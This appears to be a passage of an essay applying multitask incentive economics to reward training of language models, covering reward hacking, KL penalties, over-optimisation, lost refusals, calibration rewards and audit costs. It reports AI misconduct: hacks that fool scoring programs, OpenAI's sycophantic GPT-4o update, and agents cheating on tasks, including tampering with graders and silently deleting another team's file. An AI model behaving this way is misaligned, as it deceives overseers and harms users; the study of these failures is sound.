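If moving away from the base policy does no harm of its own, the best k is again where Cov(V, R) falls to zero. Stopping is justified only once the covariance between the score and the unmeasured quality is negative enough to cancel the gain in the measured part, that is, when B₂Cov(Q, R) reaches −B₁Var(R).

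Qualities can compete in this way even when they are compatible. A model can be both accurate and brief, but if the scoring program gives long answers higher scores, training on those scores will make the model less brief, just as it would if accuracy and brevity competed for the model's time.

The covariance also depends on the current policy and changes as training shifts the mix of answers, whereas the teacher's C₁₂ in the example stays the same however much the school pays her. So a measured and an unmeasured quality can start as complements and end as substitutes. The good things the base policy does before any reward training are the counterpart of unpaid effort.

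### Three kinds of answer

Besides neglecting a task, an agent may inflate the measure to score well without doing the job. This can justify a weaker incentive even without noise or risk aversion. Holmström's example is the bank Wells Fargo, where some branch managers met their sales targets by opening accounts without their customers' knowledge. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, but it paid $185 million in penalties and lost far more from the damage to its reputation.

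AI systems can find tricks like this too. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mention a system that OpenAI rewarded for points in a boat-racing game. It learned to go round in circles hitting the targets that gave points, and never finished the race.

An example shows how such tricks affect the best k. Suppose a model gives good answers 50% of the time, failed answers 49% and hacks 1%. Good answers have a score R of 1 and a true value V of 1. Failed answers have 0 for both. Hacks fool the scoring program into giving them a score of 2, but they do harm, so their true value is −1.

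| k | Good | Failed | Hack | Average score | Average V | Average V without hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 49% | 1% | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 76% | 17% | 7% | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| 2.78 | 72% | 4% | 23% | 1.19 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 47% | 1% | 52% | 1.51 | −0.04 | 0.98 |

At first, training mostly replaces failures with good answers. Average V peaks at about 0.70 when k is 1.5, falls back to its starting level when k is about 2.78, and is slightly negative when k is 4.

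In the last column, the base policy never produces a hack, and failures make up the missing 1%. The peak disappears, and a larger k is always better. The scoring program is unchanged and would still give a hack 2 points. Whether a flaw in the score is a reason to weaken the reward therefore depends on what the base policy does as well as on the flaw.

Making hacks rare helps a lot but doesn't remove the peak. If the base policy hacks one time in a million and otherwise splits evenly between good answers and failures, the best k rises to about 6.2, where average V is 0.996. A developer who makes hacks less likely before reward training can then safely use a stronger reward.

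If hacks are common, however, the developer shouldn't use the score at all. When hacks make up more than one-ninth of the base policy's answers, and the rest again split evenly, Cov(V, R) is negative from the start and any positive k lowers average V. Ignoring the score is the training equivalent of paying the contractor a fixed wage. It is the better choice whenever higher-scoring answers are worse on average, even if the unmeasured quality isn't essential.

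Quality doesn't have to rise and then fall. Khalaf and colleagues, writing about methods that select among a model's answers, list four possible patterns: steady improvement, improvement then decline, immediate decline, and decline then improvement. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the related point that a score can be imperfect without producing a peak in quality. For example, a score that is too high by the same amount for every answer still ranks them correctly.

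Perhaps the most surprising pattern is that behaviour can get worse under a weak reward, then improve as the reward gets stronger. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* constructs an example. Suppose a user states a false belief. Answers that agree with the user always score 1. Of every 100 answers that correct the user, 99 score 0 and one scores 5, perhaps because it is unusually clear. Agreement scores higher on average, so a weak reward makes the model agree more. As the reward gets stronger, training increasingly favours the rare corrections that score 5, and once k is a little above 1, the model corrects users more often than it did before training.

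A trial run with a weak reward can therefore mislead a developer. It may look good even though a rare hack would ruin a run with a stronger reward, or look bad even though a stronger reward would have led the model to the best answers.

### How much harm neglect can do

In the three-answer example, average V can't fall below −1, because no answer is worse than that. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied the conditions under which the harm has no such limit. In their model, a person's utility rises with each of several attributes of the world, and the person tells a robot to increase some of them. The robot's objective, or proxy, rises with every attribute it includes but omits at least one. Every attribute uses up limited resources, so reducing one always makes room for more of another.

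Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first show that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible level. If one of these attributes were any higher, the robot could reduce it a little, use the resources to increase an attribute in the proxy, and raise its proxy score.

That may not be a disaster if the lowest level is tolerable. Their main theorem gives the conditions under which it is a disaster. Suppose that, for every level of utility, the feasible states at least that good form a compact set. Loosely, this means that a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than that level. Suppose also that the robot eventually raises its proxy as far as it can go. Then utility eventually falls to or below any given level, provided that a neglected attribute can fall far enough. Conversely, if the sets aren't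 all compact, the guarantee of harm fails for at least one incomplete proxy.

The conditions hold in a simple case with two attributes, a and b, where a + b can't exceed zero and utility is −e^(−a) − e^(−b). Adding to an attribute raises utility less the more of it there already is. A robot that starts at a = −1 and b = 1 and tries to maximise a alone raises utility at first, because a was too low. Utility goes from −3.1 to −2 when both attributes reach zero. It is back to −3.1 when a reaches 1, then falls to −20 when a is 3 and −148 when a is 5.

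The theorem has limits as an argument about reward training. It assumes that every attribute competes with every other for resources, which rules out complements. It also describes what happens once the robot has optimised its proxy as far as possible, and a developer who uses a KL penalty or ends training early doesn't optimise that far. The theorem doesn't imply that moderate optimisation does harm, and in the example the first steps help.

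The right assumption about how far an attribute can fall depends on the job. A bad answer about a router wastes an afternoon, but a model with access to a company's files and accounts can do much more damage, so the case for stopping early is stronger for that model.

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest is for the robot to hold constant every attribute that the proxy leaves out. If it can, a well-chosen proxy rises only when the person's utility does. A KL penalty is a crude version of this remedy, since it discourages all changes, including good ones.

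The other remedy is to keep changing the proxy. The person picks the attributes whose increase would currently do the most good for the resources used, lets the robot make a small change, and then picks again. Each small change is an improvement if the robot doesn't waste resources. If it might waste them, only switching it off immediately is safe in the worst case. Combining the two remedies, so that the robot keeps unmentioned attributes constant while the proxy changes, eventually leads to the best possible state, under some further assumptions about the shapes of the utility function and the resource limit. Whether or not the remedies are combined, changing the proxy means the robot never pursues any single one very far.

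### A proof that evaluation always distorts

In the version of the multitask argument by Wang and Huang, an AI system divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities, only some of which the evaluation covers. More effort on a quality improves it with diminishing returns. The developer gives quality i a weight of wᵢ. The system behaves as if its own weights were

λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a quality that the evaluation covers, and

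(1 − λ)wᵢ for a quality that it doesn't.

Here rᵢ is the weight of quality i in the evaluation. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, represents how far the evaluation, rather than the developer's real aims, drives the system's behaviour. Wang and Huang suggest estimating λ by comparing how a system behaves with and without evaluation.

Wang and Huang prove (Proposition 1) that, for any λ between these limits, the system puts too little effort into the unmeasured qualities, and total value is below the best possible. The proof uses the ratio of the system's weights to the developer's, which is 1 − λ for every unmeasured quality and higher for every measured one. Because total effort is fixed, the system moves effort away from the qualities with the lowest ratio. They then argue that coverage shrinks as a system gets more tools.

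In one example, the developer values two qualities equally, but the evaluation covers only the first. Total effort, w₁, w₂ and r₁ all equal 1, and each quality equals twice the square root of the effort spent on it. Splitting effort equally gives the highest total value, 2.83. With λ = 0.5, the system spends 80% of its effort on the measured quality, and the value falls to 2.68. With λ = 0.9, it spends 99%, and the value falls to 2.19.

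In this example, reducing the evaluation's influence always helps, so λ = 0 is best. This is because the weights at λ = 0 are wᵢ, the developer's own. The result therefore depends on the assumption that a system already shares its developer's values to whatever extent evaluation doesn't drive it. But developers use reward training largely because a base policy doesn't do what they want.

Suppose instead that, without evaluation, the system gives the first quality a weight of only 0.2 and the second a weight of 1. The value at λ = 0 is then 2.35, and raising λ to 0.5 increases it to 2.82, very close to the best possible. Evaluation helps here, even though it covers only one quality, because the system was underweighting that quality.

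Wang and Huang's model fixes the total effort, which also favours weak incentives. A stronger reward can only redistribute effort in their model, whereas the seamstress and the teacher work harder when pay rises. Reward training can likewise turn failures into successes, as it does in the three-answer example before the hacks take over. If total effort in the model were 1 + λ instead of 1, with the original weights, the value would be 2.83 at λ = 0, 3.29 at λ = 0.5 and 3.02 at λ = 0.9, so a moderate incentive would be better than a very weak or very strong one.

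So the proposition shows that incomplete evaluation leaves some distortion, but not that a weaker reward would be better. To judge that, a developer would need to compare the trained model with the same model under a different k, rather than with a perfect model.

Wang and Huang also propose a distortion index, which is the ratio of the system's weight on a quality to the developer's. If the reward model is differentiable, a developer could estimate part of the index before deployment by calculating how strongly the score responds to each quality. They claim that a measured quality gets too much effort exactly when its index is above 1. That can't be right when total effort is fixed, because whether a quality gets too much then depends on how its index compares with those of the other qualities. In the example with λ = 0.5, the measured quality has an index of exactly 1 and still gets 80%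 of the effort instead of 50%.

They acknowledge that qualities may be linked, so that work on reasoning, for instance, improves both accuracy and coherence, but they think this reduces the distortion without removing it. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, such links between tasks can also change the best incentive. With c = −0.25 in the teacher's example, raising the commission from zero to 1.25 increases her unmeasured effort from 1.07 to 1.40, so a school that kept the commission low would get less of both kinds of teaching.

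## Experiments on models trained hard for what is measured

Under the multitask argument, rewarding only right answers should weaken any quality that tends to come with low-scoring answers, such as a willingness to admit ignorance. Unrelated qualities should stay about the same, and qualities that go along with being right should improve. A weaker reward is better only if the losses also grow with reward strength until they outweigh the gains.

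Comparing a model before and after training tests only the first of these predictions. A model can lose something in training and still be much better overall. The most direct test would be to train the same base model on the same reward at several strengths and then measure what the reward left out.

### Refusing to answer

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models on about 40,000 competition maths problems. Two were base models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and two had already learned to follow instructions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A right answer earned 1 point, and a wrong answer or a refusal earned 0. An exam scored this way encourages students to guess. Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know.

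Shi and colleagues then gave the models problems that have no answer, for instance because a necessary number is missing. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the problems in one such set, UMWP, before training and 8% after 200 training steps. The other three models ended at 1% or less. Refusals fell for every model on all three sets.

The covariance identity explains why refusals become rarer on ordinary problems. Suppose a model refuses a problem 30% of the time, gets it right 35% of the time and gets it wrong 35% of the time. Refusals score below average, so with k = 3 the ideal policy refuses only 4% of the time. Fewer refusals do no harm on a problem that has an answer, since the model is now right 92% of the time.

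The harm comes on unanswerable problems, which weren't part of the training. Refusals fell there too because the same parameters produce answers to both kinds of problem, and these models apparently didn't learn to tell them apart. Unlike the teacher, the models weren't short of time. The harm came from a habit of always answering, which earns points on answerable problems.

Shi and colleagues set the coefficient on the KL penalty to 0.001, which corresponds to k = 1000, so the penalty hardly restrained the models. They used the same coefficient in every run, so we can't tell from their results how many refusals a weaker reward would have preserved.

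Reward training can have similar side effects outside language models. *Dual-Grained Policy Optimization for Hallucination Reduction in Flow-Based RL* (2026) finds that reward training increases visual errors in flow-based models, a kind of image generator. It attributes this partly to feedback that focuses on small details of an image.

### Following instructions

A model can also get the answer right while ignoring the user's instructions about how to give it. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) took 420 maths problems and added instructions that a program could check, such as answering in Chinese or using no commas. They trained four Qwen base models with GRPO, mainly rewarding right answers, and counted the problems on which each model followed every instruction.

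| Model | Reasoning score before | Reasoning score after | All instructions followed before | All instructions followed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.2 | 14.6 | 42 of 420 | 40 of 420 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.6 | 28.4 | 67 of 420 | 44 of 420 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 18.9 | 24.9 | 39 of 420 | 35 of 420 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.7 | 32.6 | 41 of 420 | 33 of 420 |

All four models followed instructions less often after training, but only the drop for Qwen2.5-7B is too large to attribute easily to chance. That drop was 23 problems, with a standard error of about 10. The other three models' scores fell by two to eight problems each. Their scores also had little room to fall, since these models followed all the instructions on only about a tenth of the problems before training.

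Part of the cause seems to be that the models reason at length and lose track of the request. Fu and colleagues repeated the instructions at the end of a model's reasoning, just before its answer. Qwen3-32B then followed all of them on 59% of the problems instead of 44%, so it must have been able to follow many of the instructions it had ignored. But its share of right answers fell from 70% to 64%. Following instructions and answering correctly therefore seem to compete, although the procedure also made the model reason for longer.

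*ReasonIF* (2025) tested whether open reasoning models follow instructions about the reasoning itself, such as which language to think in. Even the best model followed them less than 25% of the time. We can't tell from this score whether reward training lowered it.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and urge them towards impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

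According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals. One update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the update's combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, suppose the main signal gives a frank answer one point more than a flattering one, while users' ratings favour the flattering answer by two points. If the ratings have a weight of 0.25, the frank answer still leads by half a point, but if their weight rises to 0.75, the flattering answer leads by half a point. Raising k therefore makes flattery rarer under the first weighting and more common under the second. Under the second weighting, lowering k would limit the damage, but correcting the weights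 would reverse the incentive. Holmström gave similar advice about substitute tasks, where what matters is the rate for one task relative to the other.

OpenAI's tests before the release missed the problem. The new version did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released it anyway. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

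The case fits the multitask argument well, but the evidence is OpenAI's early diagnosis, not an experiment. The update also changed how the model used memory and added more recent data. OpenAI doesn't report how much sycophancy increased, or what happened in a version without the new signal.

### Abilities that survive or improve

Training a model on one subject doesn't necessarily make it worse at others. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 15,000 maths problems, rewarding only right answers. Its average accuracy on five sets of other questions, covering areas such as trivia, science and common sense, rose from 47.8% to 52.5%. Some of this gain may come from learning to give answers in the requested form, which base models often fail to do. In a second run, they trained the model on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining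 facts from several passages. Accuracy on other kinds of questions stayed about the same, going from 53.3% to 53.9%.

The maths run improved one unrewarded quality but slightly worsened another, the model's calibration on the other questions. Calibration is how closely the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, and the average gap between the two rose from 0.45 to 0.49.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, studied whether models forget old skills when they learn new ones. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry questions and using software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They compared reward training (GRPO with a pass/fail score and no KL penalty) with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate a fixed set of example answers. They then tested the language models on six older benchmarks, including general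 knowledge, programming and following instructions.

Results on the older benchmarks barely changed as reward training made the models better at the new task. The models forgot much more with supervised fine-tuning, and in maths even a small gain on the new task came with a sharp drop in performance on other tasks.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that forgetting depended mainly on how far a model had moved from its base policy on the new task, as measured by KL divergence. This divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting for a small image classifier and 71% for the language models. They averaged it over the base policy's answers. Averaging over the trained policy's answers, as the KL penalty does, gave 93% in the image experiments. Reward training moves a model less because the model learns only from answers it already gives. When they chose the examples for supervised fine-tuning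 to keep the small network as close as possible to its starting point, it forgot even less than with reward training.

Other experiments had similar results. Fu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B to imitate another model's worked solutions. The number of problems on which it followed all the instructions fell from 67 to 33, whereas reward training reduced it to 44. Its reasoning also improved less than with reward training. Damani and colleagues added a short warm-up on 500 examples before one of their reward-training runs. The resulting model's accuracy outside maths was 43.8%, below the base model's 47.8%, and they suspect that the warm-up caused forgetting.

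The formula for the ideal policy helps explain why a strong reward need not cause much forgetting. With scores of 0 and 1, a very large k leaves only the base policy's right answers, in their original proportions. The KL divergence therefore cannot exceed −log p, where p is the probability that the base policy gets the question right. If p is 20%, the limit is 1.6, however strong the reward. Shenfeld and colleagues prove a related result, that an idealised version of reward training ends at the fully successful policy closest to the starting point. If the score is open-ended and normally distributed, the KL divergence has no such limit and grows with k². A developer worried about forgetting therefore has less reason to weaken a pass/fail reward than an open-ended one.

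These findings are compatible with the loss of refusals. Most of the older benchmarks, like the new tasks, give credit for right answers, so a model that always answers loses few points on them. A combined score on six benchmarks can also hide a decline in one of them. Reward training seems to preserve a model's knowledge better than its tendency to answer "I don't know".

### Changing the strength of the reward

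When Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on right answers, its reasoning score rose by 14.8 points, and the share of problems on which it followed every instruction fell by 5.5 percentage points. A developer would regret the whole run only if they valued a point of instruction-following more than about 2.7 times as much as a point of reasoning. Even a developer who doesn't regret the run might do better with a weaker reward, if the last steps of training reduced instruction-following more and improved reasoning less than the first steps did. Checking this requires results from runs with rewards of different strengths.

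Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with the same pass/fail reward but different settings. The models that learned the new task best forgot hardly more of their general skills than the rest did, which is evidence against weakening a pass/fail reward to protect those skills. However, the settings changed more than how hard the models were trained, and the benchmarks didn't cover qualities like willingness to refuse.

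Fu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B further reward training with different limits on the length of its answers. An answer over the limit earned nothing.

| Limit during training, in tokens | Reasoning score | All instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 36.1 | 72 of 420 |
| 1,000 | 28.7 | 80 of 420 |
| 2,000 | 36.3 | 69 of 420 |
| 4,000 | 40.0 | 71 of 420 |
| 8,000 | 39.8 | 60 of 420 |

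They interpret these results as a trade-off between reasoning and obedience. The pattern is suggestive, but the difference between the highest and lowest counts, 80 and 60, is slightly less than two standard errors. Raising the limit from 4,000 to 8,000 tokens also did not improve reasoning, even though the number of instructions followed fell.

This experiment doesn't isolate reward strength either, because the limit affects which answers earn a reward. A correct 5,000-token answer scores 1 under the highest limit and 0 under the others. So the models learned from different measures, much as if a factory had changed what counts as a finished shirt rather than what it pays per shirt.

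A cleaner test could repeat the setup of Shi and colleagues with several KL coefficients, keeping the problems and scores the same, and record accuracy and refusals at regular intervals. If accuracy levelled off while refusals kept falling, the developer should use a weaker reward or stop sooner. If most refusals disappeared in the first few steps, before accuracy had improved much, a weaker reward would preserve many of them only by giving up most of the accuracy gain, so the developer would need a different remedy.

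### Cheating rates across models

Comparisons between companies' finished models are even harder to interpret. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which covers 20 models and gives the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a rate of 62.8% for another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash.

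Cheating in these tests included tampering with the scoring program and crossing boundaries the agent should have respected. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

The differences are large, but we can't infer from them which company used the strongest rewards. A model's cheating rate also depends on how easy its training rewards were to exploit, how often it cheated before reward training, and whether its developer later trained it not to cheat. A model that almost never cheated before reward training can cheat less under a strong reward than another model does under a weak one.

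The test situation also affects how often agents cheat. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested groups of agents built from six frontier models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and had no earlier submissions to look at, 33% cheated, compared with 94% of agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. The difference came from what the agents had seen, with no further reward training.

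Even the order of the companies can change between tests. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of AISI's capability evaluations. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives the rates from AISI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026: three OpenAI models tried to cheat in 11.4% to 14.1% of runs, and two Anthropic models in 7.8% and 9.1%. In Gray Swan's tests of newer models, an OpenAI model had the lowest rate. To measure the effect of reward strength, Gray Swan would need several copies of one model, trained on the same reward at different strengths.

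### Rewarding the neglected quality

A developer can start measuring what the reward leaves out instead of weakening the reward. Shi and colleagues repeated their training after replacing 10% of the problems with unanswerable ones, on which a refusal earned 1 point and any other answer earned 0. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then refused 85% of the unanswerable UMWP problems, compared with 8% after the original training. Its accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on a set of school maths problems and from 57% to 50% on problems from a harder competition, but stayed at 72% on MATH-500. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B refused only 4% of the UMWP set when 10% of its training problems were unanswerable, but it refused most unanswerable questions when the share was 30%.

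The new habit also spread beyond maths. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, up from 9%. All the answerable questions in the study's tests were about maths, so the tests don't rule out that the model now also refuses factual questions it could have answered.

Even a crude addition to the reward can improve instruction-following. In one version of their training, Fu and colleagues gave a model an extra 0.1 points for marking off its reasoning in the required format. Qwen2.5-7B then followed all the instructions on 61 of the 420 problems, compared with 44 without the extra reward, though its reasoning score fell from 28.4 to 24.8. The two models specialised in maths didn't benefit.

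For calibration, Damani and colleagues found a reward that avoids this trade-off in theory. The model gives an answer and its confidence, q, that the answer is right. It earns 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between q and that result. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)²

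The last term is zero when q = p, so stating confidence honestly gives the highest expected reward. That reward is p², which is larger for answers more likely to be right. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% gives an expected reward of 0.36, while claiming certainty gives 0.20.

Rewarding calibration alone would be a mistake, because a model could get a perfect score of zero by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating zero confidence in it, while an honest answer with 60% confidence would earn −0.24 on average. Some rewards that combine correctness with calibration fail too. If the penalty for misplaced confidence is logarithmic, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right earns about −0.19 on average, which is still worse than the zero earned by a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence.

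Damani and colleagues compared this reward with the ordinary one on HotpotQA, using the same base model for both. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers.

| | Base model | Reward for right answers | Reward for right answers and calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HotpotQA | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error on HotpotQA | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
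| Accuracy on other questions | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error on other questions | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

With the ordinary reward, the calibration error on HotpotQA fell to 0.37, but only because the model was right more often. A model with 63% accuracy would have the same error if it claimed to be certain of every answer. The trained model's stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Adding calibration to the reward nearly eliminated the error on HotpotQA and halved it on other questions, but lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one percentage point.

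Changing the reward reduced the error much more than asking the model to reflect. When Damani and colleagues prompted the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, the error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained for calibration had an error of 0.09 even when they told it to skip the analysis.

A developer can also leave the reward unchanged and train a second network to judge whether the first one's answers are right. On HotpotQA, the best such network had a calibration error of 0.07. In the maths experiments, a second network distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than the model trained for calibration did. However, this method requires the developer to train and run two large models.

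Calibration is unusually easy to add to a reward, because the program that marks the answer also provides everything needed to mark the model's confidence. Adding unanswerable problems takes more work. Shi and colleagues had another model, o3-mini, rewrite competition problems to make them unanswerable, and two of the researchers checked a sample by hand because crowd workers couldn't reliably judge problems that hard. About 13% of the rewritten problems were faulty.

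## The cost of measuring and auditing

Checking every rewritten problem by hand would have given Shi and colleagues a more accurate reward but taken much more of their time. Employers make similar decisions about inspectors and sales records. Expensive measurement is a reason for weak incentives. Conversely, an employer who wants strong incentives has more reason to pay for a good measure. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts called this the monitoring intensity principle in their 1992 textbook, *Economics, Organization and Management*.

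### Why stronger pay justifies better measurement

Suppose an employer can reduce the variance of the measure, σ², by spending money, and let M(σ²) be the cost of keeping it at that level. The surplus that employer and worker share is then

e − c(e) − ½rα²σ² − M(σ²)

Effort depends on the commission rate α but not on the variance σ², so cutting the variance by one unit adds ½rα² to the surplus. The employer should keep paying to reduce the variance until the next unit of reduction costs that much. With r = 2, a unit of reduction is worth 0.09 at a commission rate of 0.3 and 0.36 at a rate of 0.6, so doubling the rate quadruples its value.

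If M is 0.04/σ², for example, the employer should accept a variance of 0.67 at the lower rate but only 0.33 at the higher one. A better measure also makes a higher rate worthwhile, so the employer has to choose the rate and the variance together. With an effort cost of ½e², the best combination is a rate of 0.6 and a variance of 0.33. If measurement costs a quarter as much, the best rate rises to 0.8 and the best variance falls to 0.125.

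The value of precision, ½rα², is zero when r is zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe pay as having two functions, allocating risk and rewarding work, and in the one-task model a more precise measure helps only with the first. An employer of a risk-neutral worker shouldn't spend a cent on making the count less noisy. (Paying an inspector to look at seams is another matter, since the inspector measures something the shirt count leaves out.)

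Ordinary reward training has an r of zero, so the classical form of the principle doesn't apply to it. But noise that is new at each step still increases the compute the developer needs, and the increase is larger when the incentive is stronger. In the idealised training, each step multiplies an answer's probability by e^(ηR). If each step uses a new noisy score with error variance σ², then after T steps the errors have added a random amount with variance Tη²σ² to the log of the answer's probability, before rescaling. Since k = ηT, this variance equals k²σ²/T. Doubling the reward strength k therefore takes four times as many steps if the developer wants to keep the variance the same.

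That resembles the α²σ² term in the worker's risk premium, but here collecting more scores works as well as making each score more accurate. If generating answers is cheap, the developer should grade each answer only once. One grade on each of twenty answers averages out the graders' errors as well as two grades on each of ten, and it covers more of what the model does.

### What it is worth to remove persistent error

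Collecting more scores doesn't reduce persistent error. In the earlier example with normally distributed errors, where each unit of KL divergence lowered quality by one unit, the net gain from training was ks² − k²(s² + σ²)/2. The variance of true quality is s², and the variance of the persistent error is σ². Reducing σ² by one unit raises the net gain by k²/2.

The monitoring intensity principle has a counterpart in training. The harder a developer intends to optimize for a score, the more it is worth spending to correct the score's persistent errors. This holds even if no one involved is risk-averse.

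Correcting a learned reward model often means paying people for more labels. Suppose s² is 1, a unit of quality is worth $100,000 to the developer, and a reward model trained on n labels has an error variance of 10,000/n. The developer chooses n and the reward strength together.

| Price of a label | Labels bought | Error variance | Best k | Spending on labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.25 | 34,700 | 0.29 | 0.78 | $8,700 |
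| $1 | 12,400 | 0.81 | 0.55 | $12,400 |
| $4 | 1,200 | 8.5 | 0.11 | $4,700 |

When each label costs $4, the developer buys few labels and trains very little on them, like an employer who counts output only roughly and pays a fixed wage.

The assumption that error falls in proportion to 1/n is generous, because it covers only the mistakes that the reward model makes from seeing too few examples. If the labelers all prefer long answers, another 10,000 labels will only teach the reward model that preference more exactly. To remove that error, the developer needs different labels, perhaps from people with more time or expertise, and those usually cost more.

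### Over-optimisation curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, 2022) is the classic study measuring how reward-model errors limit training. Asking people to judge quality at every stage would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on pairs of answers that the large one had labelled. They then optimised a language model against the small reward models and tracked the large one's score as the measure of true quality.

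They did this with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. In both cases true quality usually rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, the best-of-n curves fitted

quality gain = d(a − bd)

where a describes how quickly quality improves at first and b how quickly the errors catch up. For reinforcement learning, the formula was d(a − b log d). Reward models with more parameters or more labels generally reached higher peaks, though ones trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance at predicting the labels.

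The best-of-n curve peaks where a − 2bd = 0, at d = a/(2b), and its height there is a²/(4b). If more labels halve b and leave a alone, the best distance and the peak gain both double. The compute needed to get there goes up far more, because the KL divergence of best-of-n is about log n − (n − 1)/n. With a = 1:

| b | Best d | KL divergence | Answers drawn per question | Peak gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
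| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 4 | 147 | 1 |
| 0.125 | 4 | 16 | 24 million | 2 |

A developer who halves b from 0.5 to 0.25 but still draws six answers raises the gain to about 0.75 and achieves only half of the improvement that the better reward model makes possible. At a given distance d, each unit cut from b adds d² to the gain. Better labels therefore help little near the base policy but a lot far from it. Compute limits how far the developer can move, and in this example it runs out well before the last row.

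These curves came from one family of models and a simulated judge, and more recent work suggests that the shape isn't universal. Khalaf and colleagues also list a pattern that declines from the start, which corresponds to a negative *a*. Reducing *b* doesn't help in that case, because the best distance is zero whatever *b* is, so the developer has to change what earns a high score.

Egashira and colleagues' "python" checker is another reason to be cautious about label budgets. Its error was rare at first, so labels spread evenly over the base model's answers would mostly have confirmed that the checker worked.

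Developers can often find hacks with fewer labels by sampling answers from partway through training. In the earlier example with good answers, failures and hacks, hacks make up 1% of the base policy's answers, so a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none. After training with k = 1.5, hacks make up about 7%, and that chance falls below 0.1%. If the developer then corrects the score for hacks from 2 to 0, average quality approaches 1 as k increases, instead of peaking at 0.70.

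### Rare checks with large penalties

In a 1968 article on crime and punishment, the economist Gary Becker proposed that a government could save money by catching fewer offenders and fining them more. A risk-neutral offender compares the gain from an offence with the penalty multiplied by the probability of being caught. Catching twice as many offenders requires more police, but doubling a fine costs very little.

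Employers can't go very far in replacing frequent audits with large penalties. Workers have limited savings, and an honest worker who might lose a year's pay over an auditor's mistake will want compensation for the risk. Kvaloy and Olsen (2012) make the corresponding point about very large bonuses paid with low probability.

Becker's scheme of rare audits and large penalties gives a model in training a noisy penalty, even though the model has no savings to exhaust and no aversion to risk. Suppose a developer audits 1% of answers and subtracts 100 points whenever an audit finds cheating. The average penalty for cheating is 1 point, the same as if the developer audited every answer and subtracted 1, but the variance is 0.01 × 100² − 1² = 99. Estimating the average with a standard error of 0.1 therefore takes about 9,900 cheating answers, of which the developer audits about 99. With full auditing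 and nothing else varying, one answer would be enough.

Other things do vary in practice, and then rare audits can save money. Suppose other differences between answers add a variance of v, generating an answer costs G, and auditing it costs A. The number of answers needed is proportional to v − 1 + 1/p, where p is the share audited, and each costs G + pA on average. Multiplying the two and minimising over p gives

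p = √(G / ((v − 1)A))

if v is above 1 and the result is no more than 1. With v = 5, answers at one cent each and audits at a dollar, the best share is 5%.

| Share audited | Penalty | Answers needed | Audits | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 500 | 500 | $505 |
| 5% | 20 | 2,400 | 120 | $144 |
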